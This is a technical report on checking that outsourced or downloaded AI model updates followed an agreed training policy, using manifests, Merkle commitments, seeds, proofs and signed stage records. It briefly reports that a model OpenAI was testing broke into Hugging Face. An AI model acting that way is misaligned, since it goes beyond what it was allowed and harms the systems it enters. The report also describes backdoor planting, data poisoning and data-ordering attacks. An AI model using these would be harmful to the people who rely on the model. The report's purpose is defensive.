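# Checking that updates to third-party AI models followed the agreed training policy

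## What a model supplier promises, and how a training step can go wrong

A third-party AI model is one that an outside supplier trains and delivers as a file or an online service. Suppliers also deliver updates, which are new versions made by training an earlier version further. The customer and supplier can agree on a training policy for an update, which specifies the data the supplier may use, the training method and settings, and the stages the work must include. It is hard to check afterwards whether the supplier followed the policy, because the customer receives a file of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone how they were produced.

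Organisations buy training from others largely because of cost. Even adapting an existing model takes expensive processors and people who know how to run them. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore designed *OVIG*, a system for checking outsourced training, around a customer who hands the work to a cloud provider and sees little of what happens there. Other customers download a model that someone else has already trained, mainly from the online hub Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November 2026 and found malware in five (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Many models on the hub descend from a few well-known ones. Alibaba says more than 300,000 models derive from its Qwen family, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

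### The parties and the path of an update

The maker of a base model trains it from scratch on general text and then publishes or licenses it. A fine-tuner trains the base model further for some purpose. A hub or marketplace stores the result and offers it to others, and a user downloads it or sends requests to a hosted copy. In this report, the supplier is whoever trains and delivers the model, usually the fine-tuner. The verifier is whoever checks the supplier's claims, and can be the marketplace, the customer or an outside auditor.

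To produce an update, the supplier obtains the base model, filters a set of training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, trains it to refuse harmful requests, evaluates it, converts the file to a convenient format and uploads it. The marketplace lists the file next to a "model card", the supplier's written description of the model, and the user downloads the file.

The end user mostly has to rely on the supplier's word. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes "symbolic" files, such as training scripts, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading, from "trained" files, whose behaviour no one can infer by inspection. Users therefore depend more on the description of a trained file, but descriptions are becoming less detailed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found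 that model cards were getting shorter and relying more on templates and automatically generated text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Sometimes a supplier doesn't even name the base model. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) that this came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor had a commercial licence through a partner, but its customers could not have known whether it did.

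### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Fine-tuning changes them in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a set of examples.

Suppose a customer orders an update to a model with 7 billion weights, and the supplier is to train it on 200,000 examples, each a question with a good answer. The training program takes the examples in batches of 64. For each batch it computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the wanted ones, and then the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. In the simplest version,

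θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · g(t)

where θ(t) stands for the weights before step t, g(t) for the gradient and η(t) for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. One such change is an optimiser step. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 200,000 / 64 = 3,125 steps.

Most suppliers use a more elaborate rule. The common AdamW optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to decide how far the weight moves. A saved copy of the weights is therefore not enough to resume a run exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, requires every checkpoint to contain the weights under training, both averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. If the supplier omits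 one of these, a rerun can drift from the original even though the saved weights look plausible.

The customer in the example does not pay for changes to all 7 billion weights. The supplier uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank, A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. With rank 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. A and B together form the LoRA adapter. Suppliers often deliver only the adapters, which the user must combine with the base model.

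The training policy for this order has three more clauses. At most 5% of the examples, or 10,000, may be medical. After the 3,125 steps, the supplier must run a safety-training stage, in which the model learns to refuse certain requests, and then an evaluation.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

Most methods for checking such an order rest on a few tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A user who knows the right hash can therefore confirm that a download is exactly the intended file. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly that text. It does not show that the text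 is true, because a supplier can also sign a false account of a training run.

A commitment lets a supplier fix data now without revealing them. Xia and colleagues have the supplier attach a secret random number to the record of each step and publish the hash of the two together. An outsider learns nothing useful from the hash, but if the supplier later opens the record, the verifier can recompute the hash and check whether the record has changed. Commitments to large datasets usually use a Merkle tree. A program hashes every example, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For the 200,000 examples in the order, the supplier can show that a particular example belongs to the set by supplying about 18 intermediate hashes.

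A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such a proof to a whole training run. The verifier sees the hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program, the commitment to the data and the hash of the final weights. The batches, the intermediate values and the optimiser's running averages stay secret. The proof shows that some sequence of correctly computed steps on permitted batches leads from the starting weights to the final weights.

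### Skipped, tampered and out-of-policy work

A supplier's work can depart from the policy in three ways, each of which can occur in a single optimiser step or a whole pipeline stage. The table gives an example of each for the order above.

| Fault | In an optimiser step | In a pipeline stage |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | The supplier runs 1,500 of the 3,125 steps and bills for all of them | The supplier delivers the model without safety training |
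| Tampered | Someone raises the learning rate tenfold for 50 steps | Someone swaps the checkpoint between fine-tuning and safety training |
| Out of policy | A batch contains an example from a forbidden source | The data filter lets through 16,000 medical examples instead of 10,000 |

A supplier can skip most of the agreed training without the client noticing. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, give the example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives one pass over 50,000. The supplier has done a sixth of the work, yet the model may pass rough checks and perform worse only on unusual inputs.

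Counting steps is not enough, because a supplier can also reduce the computation in each step. In the example, a supplier that uses batches of 32 can run all 3,125 steps and still leave out half of the data. Here this counts as tampering, because the steps took place but under altered settings. Xia and colleagues call it "compute reduction" and include in it the use of a base model that needs less computation. They list seven families of possible cheating: skipped steps, reduced computation, altered gradients, manipulated randomness, false settings or undeclared data, forged files, and a training history that the supplier rewrites afterwards. The last two are faults in the evidence more than in the training, and they are why verifiers want commitments early.

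Suppose someone alters step 1,000 of a training run. The supplier's program then computes the remaining 2,125 steps correctly but from the wrong starting point, so each of them passes a check of its own arithmetic even though the final weights are wrong. To find the fault, a verifier who checks isolated steps must check step 1,000 itself, while one who reruns a longer stretch will notice it if the stretch includes that step.

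In out-of-policy work, by contrast, every calculation may be right. The trouble lies in what the supplier fed into it. A forbidden example is at least visible in one batch, but an exceeded quota may not be visible in any. Five per cent of 64 is 3.2, and in a shuffled dataset some batches will contain six or seven medical examples by chance while others contain none. What counts is the total over the pass. Akgül and colleagues write the rule as

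Σ M · e(t) ≤ γ

where e(t) marks the examples in batch t, the table M assigns each example to its categories, and γ lists the quotas. For the medical category in the example, γ is 10,000. Someone still has to decide which examples are medical, and the formula takes those labels as given.

### Dishonest suppliers and honest ones with intruders

The most obvious motive for cheating is money. The customer pays for processor time, and a supplier that runs only half the steps keeps most of what the customer paid for the rest. A supplier may also want to hide its use of certain data, for instance because it had no licence for them or a customer had forbidden their use. It then has a reason to falsify the record even if it ran every step.

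Sabotage, by contrast, need not save any computation. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, alleging that he had tampered with the code of an internal training project because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to TechNode (2024), and said that its official projects were unaffected. Fortune (2024) described social media posts that had put the damage at up to $10 million. Jin and colleagues imagine a less conspicuous insider, who adds training examples that teach the model a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) and deletes the examples after training.

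In both cases the company itself may be honest, as it may be when an outsider tampers with the model. On November 8, 2026, an intruder replaced the DeepSeek model that Prime Intellect was hosting with a copy modified to remove its refusals, which answered customers for 53 hours. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that the copy's scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged. Models modified in this way are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 on the hub in July with tags indicating that their makers had removed the safeguards. Hubs are also targets. That same month, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack…* (2026).

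Jin and colleagues treat the "misbehaving or compromised" supplier as one adversary, which is prudent because the customer cannot tell the two cases apart from outside. But the difference still affects which checks are useful. An honest supplier that has been compromised wants to find the intruder and will keep truthful records, so signatures and hashes at each handover help a great deal, unless the intruder also has the signing key. A dishonest supplier writes the records and holds the key, so a verifier needs evidence that does not depend on the supplier's good faith, such as an independent rerun of some training steps.

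### Four claims about one update

When a supplier presents an update as "verified", the word can refer to any of four claims:

- The run followed the policy.
- This file came from that run.
- This file is the one now in service.
- The model behaves well.

Each claim can be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence. Xia and colleagues point out that a supplier can produce a finished model and a believable loss curve without doing the agreed work, so these are not enough to show that the run followed the policy. Benchmark scores are not enough either, because Su and colleagues built an attack that changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its overall scores almost unchanged.

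A supplier can also carry out the 3,125 steps faithfully and then upload a different file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying signed statements about training to the hash of the exact file, so that nobody can attach them to another one. But the hash only identifies the file. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a matching hash is no evidence that the stated procedure produced the checkpoint, because a second training run does not normally give the same bits. The verifier also needs a record of the run that ends in that hash, and a reason to believe it.

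Users who download the file can check that it is the one in service by computing the hash themselves, but customers of a hosted model cannot. A perfect training record for the original DeepSeek model would not have made Prime Intellect's customers any safer.

A training run that follows the policy can still produce a model that behaves badly, because the 10,000 permitted medical examples may contain bad advice. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the supplier has openly committed to from the scope of their audit, and Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor.

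Most of the available checks address only the first two claims, about the training run and the origin of the file. These include the sampled reruns of Xia and colleagues and of Su and colleagues, and the proofs of Akgül and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also audit the hosted model's answers, because a provider that trained honestly may still serve a cheaper model.

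## Writing a training policy that can be checked, and fixing it before training starts

Suppliers and customers usually write a training policy for people to read, often in wording too loose for a program to check. For example, "a suitable learning rate" gives the program no number to compare with the one the supplier used. The two sides therefore have to translate the policy into a manifest, a machine-readable file with an exact value or rule for every clause, and fix it with a hash before training starts.

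### From a policy to a manifest

The manifest that Akgül and colleagues propose covers the data sources and their licences, the hashes of the preprocessing code, and the filters for selecting examples. It also records how the supplier draws batches, the placement and rank of the LoRA adapters, the optimiser's settings and schedule, and how much rounding error a check may accept. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives a similar list. Berghoff wants a verifier to be able to repeat the training exactly, so this list also includes the loss function, the total number of steps, and the order in which the weights are stored.

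Neither list has an entry for later stages such as safety training and evaluation, which the customer in our example also ordered. A manifest for that order could look like this:

```
sources:        customer support logs; one named public dataset
licences:       customer-owned; CC-BY-4.0
preprocessing:  SHA-256 hash of the filter program
adapters:       rank 8, attention layers only, all other weights frozen
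optimiser:      AdamW, beta1 0.9, beta2 0.95, weight decay 0.05
learning rate:  peak 0.0002, warm-up over 94 steps, then cosine decay
batches:        64 examples, 3,125 steps, one pass, no repeats
seed:           issued by the customer after registration
quota:          label "medical", at most 10,000 examples
stages:         filter, fine-tune, safety-train, evaluate, convert
```

The AdamW settings and the shape of the schedule come from Akgül and colleagues' tests. The two sides must also agree on the file format, because a single extra space changes the hash. Berghoff recommends a standard list and layout so that different organisations can check each other's runs.

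The filter program's hash identifies the code but does not show that the supplier ran it. To check that, a verifier has to run the same code on the same raw data and compare the results, or rely on a signed record from someone who watched the supplier run it.

### Which clauses a program can check

Clauses differ in how much a program can settle.

| Clause | What a program can compare | What the customer takes on trust |
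|---|---|---|
| Adapters have rank 8 | The dimensions of the matrices in the delivered file | Nothing |
| The learning rate follows the schedule | The rate recorded for each step | The record, unless a rerun or a proof supports it |
| At most 10,000 medical examples | The number of examples labelled "medical" | The labels |
| Only licensed data | Each example's licence code against the permitted list | That the code is right |
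| A filter removes harmful text | The filter's hash and its output on the raw data | That the filter recognises harm |
| No harmful data | Nothing | The whole clause |

The quota and licence clauses depend on labels assigned by a person or another program, and those labels are matters of judgement. People could disagree, for example, about whether a question about vitamins in a recipe is medical. The two sides can avoid arguing about this later by naming a particular classifier in the manifest, with its hash and a threshold. An example then counts as medical if the classifier scores it above the threshold, and anyone with the data can recompute the score. The two sides may still disagree about whether the classifier is any good, but they can discuss that before training.

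"No harmful data" has no such definition, so a verifier can only check a narrower substitute. Akgül and colleagues suggest toxicity counters, which would cap the number of examples that a toxicity test flags. But an example can satisfy every such rule and still help plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested one that makes a model switch from English to German when a trigger appears in its input.

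### Committing to the dataset with a Merkle tree

The manifest describes the data, but the supplier also has to commit to the individual examples, which it does with a Merkle tree. Suppose there are eight examples, x₁ to x₈. The supplier's program hashes each one to get eight leaves, L₁ to L₈. It then joins neighbouring leaves and hashes each pair to get N₁₂, N₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. Repeating this gives N₁₄ and N₅₈, and repeating it once more gives the root. The supplier publishes only the root.

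Later the supplier wants to show that x₃ belongs to the dataset. It hands over x₃ and three hashes: L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₈. The verifier computes

L₃ = H(x₃)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

N₁₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

root = H(N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the program joins two values end to end. If the result equals the published root, x₃ was in the dataset when the supplier built the tree. To pass off a different example as x₃, the supplier would need two inputs with the same hash.

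The three hashes form the path of x₃. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the path, so a path in the full dataset has about 18 hashes, because 200,000 lies between 2¹⁷ and 2¹⁸. At 32 bytes each, 18 hashes take up 576 bytes per example.

In Akgül and colleagues' design, each leaf covers the question, the answer, and a note of the example's source, licence and preprocessing code. If a supplier changed a licence code after publishing the root, the leaf and every value above it would also change.

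The intermediate hashes can confirm a correct guess about an example, although Berghoff writes that they reveal nothing about the data. The path of x₃ includes L₄, so someone who suspects what x₄ is can hash the guess and compare the result with L₄. The supplier can prevent this by adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each example before hashing it.

### Counting a quota over the whole run

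The quota rule from the previous section is Σ M · e(t) ≤ γ. To apply it, a program multiplies M by e(t) to count the examples from each category in batch t, adds up these counts over all steps, and checks that the totals are within the limits in γ.

If x₃ and x₆ of the same eight examples are medical, the medical row of M is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with a 1 for each medical example. If the first batch contains x₁, x₃, x₆ and x₇, then e(1) is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and its product with the medical row is 2. The second batch contains the other four examples and adds 0, so the total is 2. The run passes with a cap of 2, although half of the first batch was medical.

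The customer's order caps medical examples at 10,000, so the program adds up the medical examples in all 3,125 batches and rejects the run if the total is higher. Because the manifest requires one pass with no repeats, the total must equal the number of medical labels in the dataset. A verifier who knows that the supplier followed this rule can count the labels instead.

Drawing examples with repeats can put a supplier over the cap by chance. Suppose the cap is 10,000 medical examples and the dataset has exactly that many, but the supplier draws each training example at random from the whole set, so that some come up twice and others never. The expected medical total is still 10,000, but it typically varies by about 100 either way, so an honest supplier would break the cap in roughly half of all runs. The manifest therefore has to specify whether the supplier may draw an example more than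 once. If repeats are allowed, the dataset should contain somewhat fewer medical examples than the cap.

The two sides should also decide whether to count examples, tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or both. Akgül and colleagues set ceilings in both. If medical answers are 5% of the examples but twice as long as the others, they contain almost 10% of the tokens.

A supplier that trains on nothing stays under every cap, so the manifest also needs to state the number of training steps. Fixing the total also lets the customer express a minimum as a cap. For example, if the total is 200,000 examples, the customer can require at least 15,000 examples of safe refusals by capping everything else at 185,000.

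### Public and private sampling

To check a batch, a verifier has to know which examples belonged in it. In public sampling, the supplier and the verifier both work this out from a seed, a short number that a pseudorandom generator expands into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The supplier's program uses the sequence to shuffle the numbers from 1 to 200,000 and cuts the shuffled list into batches of 64. Anyone with the seed and the same version of the program can repeat this and find, say, the 64 numbers for step 1,000. The supplier must then produce the Merkle paths for exactly those numbers.

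Some suppliers will not want outsiders to know which examples they used and when. In private sampling, the supplier keeps the numbers secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that every example in the batch has a valid path to the published root. A further proof shows that the category totals stay within the quotas. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, proving each step took about 6% longer with private sampling. They also trained an adversary to guess from the proofs whether a given example was in a hidden batch, and it did no better than chance.

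The disadvantage is that third parties cannot rerun the steps because they don't know which data to use. Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods, for instance by making every tenth pass over the data public. The example order has only one pass, so the customer would have to ask for public blocks of steps instead.

Membership proofs alone also let the supplier pick the batches. It could train repeatedly on the same few thousand permitted examples, and each would have a valid path. The proof therefore also has to cover how each batch is drawn. Akgül and colleagues include this step, using a secret number as the seed, but they do not specify who picks that number.

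### Data order and the choice of seed

A supplier who chooses the order of the training data can damage a model even when every example is permitted. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) ruined image classifiers by changing only the order of their training data. Their attacker trains a small model alongside the real one, uses it to estimate which examples are hard for the real model, and sorts the data accordingly, for instance from easy to hard.

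On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, normal training gave 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the examples into new batches, the models' best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, reached in the first pass, before the attack began. Afterwards they did little better than guessing. For a classifier of news texts, reordering intact batches barely reduced accuracy, but regrouping the examples reduced it by more than 30 percentage points in the worst cases.

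The order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous steps left behind. For plain gradient descent, the weights after one pass are approximately

θ(end) = θ(1) − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Cⱼ · gₖ

where gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, η is the learning rate, and Cⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, so its value depends on the order, and the attacker tries to make it push the weights in a bad direction.

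Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean training images, which they chose so that the images' combined gradient resembled that of doctored ones. With the more effective of two triggers and access to the model's own losses, they got the model to give 91% of triggered test images the attacker's label, compared with over 99% when they doctored the training data. But the attacker has to repeat some images and leave out others, not just reorder them, so a verifier who enforces a single pass with no repeats would catch this attack.

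*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) later found a smaller effect. The attacker arranged a short opening sequence of 20 to 100 examples and left all data and labels unchanged. By the fourth pass, every version of the attack had lowered accuracy, but the models kept learning. Both studies trained classifiers over several passes. An attacker can probably do less when a language model is fine-tuned in one pass, since learning rates are usually low and the order-dependent term shrinks with the square of η. Even so, it takes little effort to stop the supplier from choosing the data order.

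Publishing the seed doesn't stop a supplier from choosing the order of the training examples if it knows the seed before it numbers them. If the generator will draw number 5 first, the supplier can assign number 5 to the example it wants first, and number the rest the same way. The run will still follow the published seed exactly.

A supplier that has fixed the numbering but can still choose the seed has less freedom. It can't realistically find a seed that sorts 200,000 examples by difficulty, but it can find one that puts five particular examples in the last tenth of the run, where later training has little chance to overwrite their effect. About one seed in 100,000 does this, and a computer can try that many shuffles in minutes.

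The safe order is for the supplier to register the Merkle root before the verifier issues the seed. If the supplier doesn't trust the verifier either, the two can choose the seed together. The supplier commits to a secret number, the verifier then announces another, and the program hashes the two to get the seed. This also suits private sampling, because outsiders can't reconstruct the batches without the supplier's number, but the supplier then has to prove that it used the agreed seed. Computing the seed from the root alone would not work, because the supplier could change one salt, get a new root and try again.

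Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches". A manifest would therefore contain the rule for producing the seed, and the seed itself would be produced only after the manifest is registered.

### Registering the commitment before training

Akgül and colleagues propose that a notary record the Merkle root of the dataset and the hashes of the starting weights and the manifest before training starts. The notary can be a registry run by the marketplace. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, suggests a public append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones.

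A supplier that registers only after training can adapt the record to whatever happened. It can drop the forbidden examples from the list, or write down a learning rate it settled on halfway through. Early registration prevents this, but the date on the entry shows only that the commitment existed by then, and the supplier may already have trained the model. A seed issued after registration also rules that out for any run whose batches follow the seed. Nobody could have known the seed earlier, so such a run cannot have started before the registration.

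Registration does not ensure that the labels are correct. In a collection of about 9,600 traffic recordings, Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set. The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up less than 3% of the collection. Dahme's defence is to build a Merkle tree that includes the labels and have the training program stop if the data no longer match the root. This catches labels changed after the tree is built. If the 48 labels are already wrong when the supplier builds the tree, the root matches and training goes ahead.

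Registration by itself also doesn't stop a supplier from making several commitments. It could register one dataset with the forbidden examples and another without them, then show the customer whichever suits it. It could also register repeatedly to get new seeds until it gets one it likes. A registry can prevent both by accepting only one commitment at a time for each order number. Honest suppliers sometimes need to start again, for example because the learning rate was too high and the run failed. The registry should let them add a new entry that points to the old one, so the customer can see how many attempts they made.

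### Proving that data are absent, or that two datasets overlap

A customer may want to know that certain confidential records were not in the training data. A Merkle path only proves that a record is present, so it cannot show this. If the dataset has eight examples, the supplier could open all eight leaves, but that would reveal the whole dataset. It could instead sort the leaves by hash and show that a record is absent by revealing the two neighbouring leaves that the record's hash would fall between. The verifier would also need evidence that the supplier sorted the whole tree correctly.

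Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, offers a more private method. In its scenario, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records and wants to convince an auditor without showing the auditor the records.

Before training, the bank turns each of its records into a 48-byte key and publishes a commitment to the whole set of keys, and the company publishes commitments to its own training records. The same record always gives the same key, so the bank can derive keys from the company's public commitments and prove whether each key is in the bank's set. The auditor checks these proofs and a zero-knowledge proof that the company carried out the training steps correctly.

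For the bank's set, Sharma uses a "zero-knowledge set", a construction that Micali, Rabin and Kilian published in 2003. It discloses to the auditor only whether a given key is present, whereas an ordinary Merkle tree would disclose the leaf's contents. It can also prove that a key is absent, because each key belongs at one place in an enormous, mostly empty tree, and the bank can show that this place is empty.

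Requiring the bank to commit first also protects the company. Otherwise the bank could copy the company's published keys into its own set and then claim to have found an overlap.

Sharma tested the overlap check with 4,096 training records, varying the share from the bank between 5% and 100%. The auditor classified every record correctly, although Sharma did not try any forged proofs. Each membership check takes about 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. At that rate, checking the 200,000 examples in the customer's order would take about 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes, or somewhat longer if most are absent, because proofs of absence are slower.

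The training proofs require much more computation. With 256 records and 23 features per record, the company needs about 3 seconds to prove one training step, the auditor needs about half a second to check it, and the proof is about 80 kilobytes. Sharma estimates that proving 100 steps on 30,000 records would take the company around 10 hours. These figures are for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model.

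The check also finds only exact matches. If the company changes one digit in a stolen record, or one comma in a text, the key changes and the check counts the item as absent.

Sharma identifies a more serious gap in the protocol. The company commits to its data twice, once column by column for the training proof and once record by record for the overlap check, but the protocol does not yet ensure that both commitments cover the same data. A dishonest company could train on the stolen records and submit a harmless dataset for the overlap check. Sharma's first priority for further work is a proof that links the two commitments.

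## Signed records of each stage, in software and in hardware

The customer needs evidence that the supplier did what the registered manifest requires. The easiest evidence to produce is a signed record of each pipeline stage. Whoever carries out a stage hashes its input and output files, records the hashes with the stage's name, and signs the result. Security engineers call this signed statement an attestation. A verifier can line up the attestations and compare them with the stages the policy requires.

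### Comparing the records with the required stages

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed a format for such records. They meant it for ordinary software, but it works for any stage that turns some files into others. The customer, or a marketplace acting for the customer, writes and signs a "layout". The layout lists the required stages, the public keys that may sign each one, and rules about the files. For the order in our example, the entry for safety training could look like this in simplified form:

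```
stage:     safety-train
signer:    supplier's training key
inputs:    REQUIRE adapter.safetensors
           REQUIRE safety-settings.yaml
           MATCH adapter.safetensors WITH PRODUCTS FROM fine-tune
           MATCH safety-settings.yaml WITH PRODUCTS FROM order
           DISALLOW *
outputs:   CREATE safe-adapter.safetensors
           DISALLOW *
```

The "order" stage is the customer's own, and its record contains the hashes of the manifest and the settings files. A MATCH rule accepts a file only if its hash equals the one recorded at the named earlier stage. DISALLOW then rejects every file that no earlier rule accepted. The base model, the data and the training program need the same kind of rules.

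When the update arrives, in-toto's verification tool checks that the layout has valid signatures and has not expired. It also checks that each stage has enough records, that permitted keys signed them, and that the files satisfy the rules.

If the supplier skips safety training, there is no record for that stage, so verification fails. Sending the fine-tuned adapter straight to evaluation doesn't help, because the layout requires evaluation to start from the output of safety training.

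If someone swaps the checkpoint between fine-tuning and safety training, the hashes in the two records will differ. The fine-tuning record might give the adapter's hash as 3f9a…, while the safety-training record gives b271… for its input. The MATCH rule does not accept the second file, and DISALLOW rejects it. The mismatch also shows the verifier that the file changed between those two stages.

A wrong setting breaks a rule in the same way if the settings are in a file. If the supplier raises the learning rate in `safety-settings.yaml`, the file's hash no longer matches the hash of the customer's copy. A layout can also specify the command that should start a stage, but a different command generally produces only a warning, according to in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*. Important settings should therefore be in a file, not just in the command line.

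All of these checks cover only the files before and after a stage. If someone raises the learning rate inside the running program for 50 steps, the settings file stays the same and every rule passes. The rules also pass if the supplier runs only 1,500 of the 3,125 steps, or signs a record for a safety-training stage of a single step. The customer can add an "inspection" to the layout, which is a command that the verifier runs during the check. It could compare the logged learning rate with the schedule at every step. This would catch accidental deviations, but a supplier could falsify the log.

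If the supplier holds all the keys, one company vouches for the whole chain, so the customer may want an outside laboratory to carry out the evaluation and sign for it. The customer also has to keep the list of keys up to date, because in-toto does not check whether the owner of a PGP key, a common type of signing key, has revoked it. If a key is stolen, the customer has to issue a new layout without it.

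### What the current tools record

Several tools cover parts of this work, and their names often appear together in suppliers' documentation.

| Tool | What a verifier gets from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Hashes of each stage's inputs and outputs, with a signature | Whether the stage did the stated work |
| SLSA | A level for how hard it is to forge a build record | Whether the training data were right |
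| Sigstore | The signer's identity and a public log entry | Whether the signed statement is true |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signed hash for every file in a model folder | How the supplier made the files |
| CycloneDX or SPDX | A machine-readable list of data, software and base models | Whether the list is complete and correct |

in-toto is the most general of these. Its specification reached version 1.0 in June 2023, and in April 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, moved it to "graduated" status, as CNCF (2025) announced. The project now also maintains a format for signed claims about any aspect of how someone produced a piece of software. Tan and colleagues use this format for training claims, which include the versions of the data and scripts, the software environment, the training settings, the type of processor, and the start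 and end times.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that produces a record. In its Build track, level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, but that record is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record. At level 3, the platform also prevents runs from influencing each other and keeps the user's build steps from accessing the signing key. By analogy, a record that the supplier's training script writes about itself would reach level 1 at most, while level 3 would need a training service whose signing key the script can't access. The current SLSA specification, version 1.2, also has a track for source code. But Tan and colleagues point out that SLSA largely leaves out data lineage, which is most of what a training policy is about.

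Sigstore makes signing easier by linking signatures to accounts that people already have. *Sentry* (2025), a study of signing for models and datasets, describes Sigstore's three parts: a login, a digital signature with a certificate, and a public log. The supplier logs in, Sigstore certifies a fresh key for that account, and the supplier's program signs the file and enters the signature in the log. To check a model, a user must name the account that should have signed it and that account's login provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a doctored file with their own account, and the signature would be valid.

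The log, called Rekor, is append-only. Users can obtain a cryptographic proof that it contains a given signature, and account owners can watch it for signatures they did not make. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that watching is necessary because an intruder who has taken over an account can use it to sign and log malicious entries. An honest supplier that watches the log would notice such an entry. In case the supplier is dishonest, the customer can also watch the log to see whether the supplier's account signed other files during the order.

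The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies these ideas to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The accompanying program, *model-signing 1.1.1*, hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of file paths and hashes. A user who recomputes the hashes will therefore notice a changed tokenizer or configuration file as well as changed weights. The developers plan to add model-card information to the signed statement, but for now the signature covers the delivered files and does not record how the supplier trained them.

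An AI bill of materials is meant to list a model's components, such as datasets, base model, software libraries and settings, in a form that programs can read. CycloneDX and SPDX, two existing formats for listing software components, both have fields for AI. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 for claims about a release, including scan results and the permissions that the model needs. One tool, ALOHA, generates bills of materials for models on Hugging Face from information that uploaders provide, so any false statement by an uploader also ends up in the bill.

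### How many models have such records

Adoption varies widely between hubs. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF and its partners built a prototype for Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. The signature protects the file from then on but doesn't cover anything that happened before the upload.

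*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%, had signed changes. Outsiders could not easily check even these signatures, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Signing has since become easier, so the share may be higher now.

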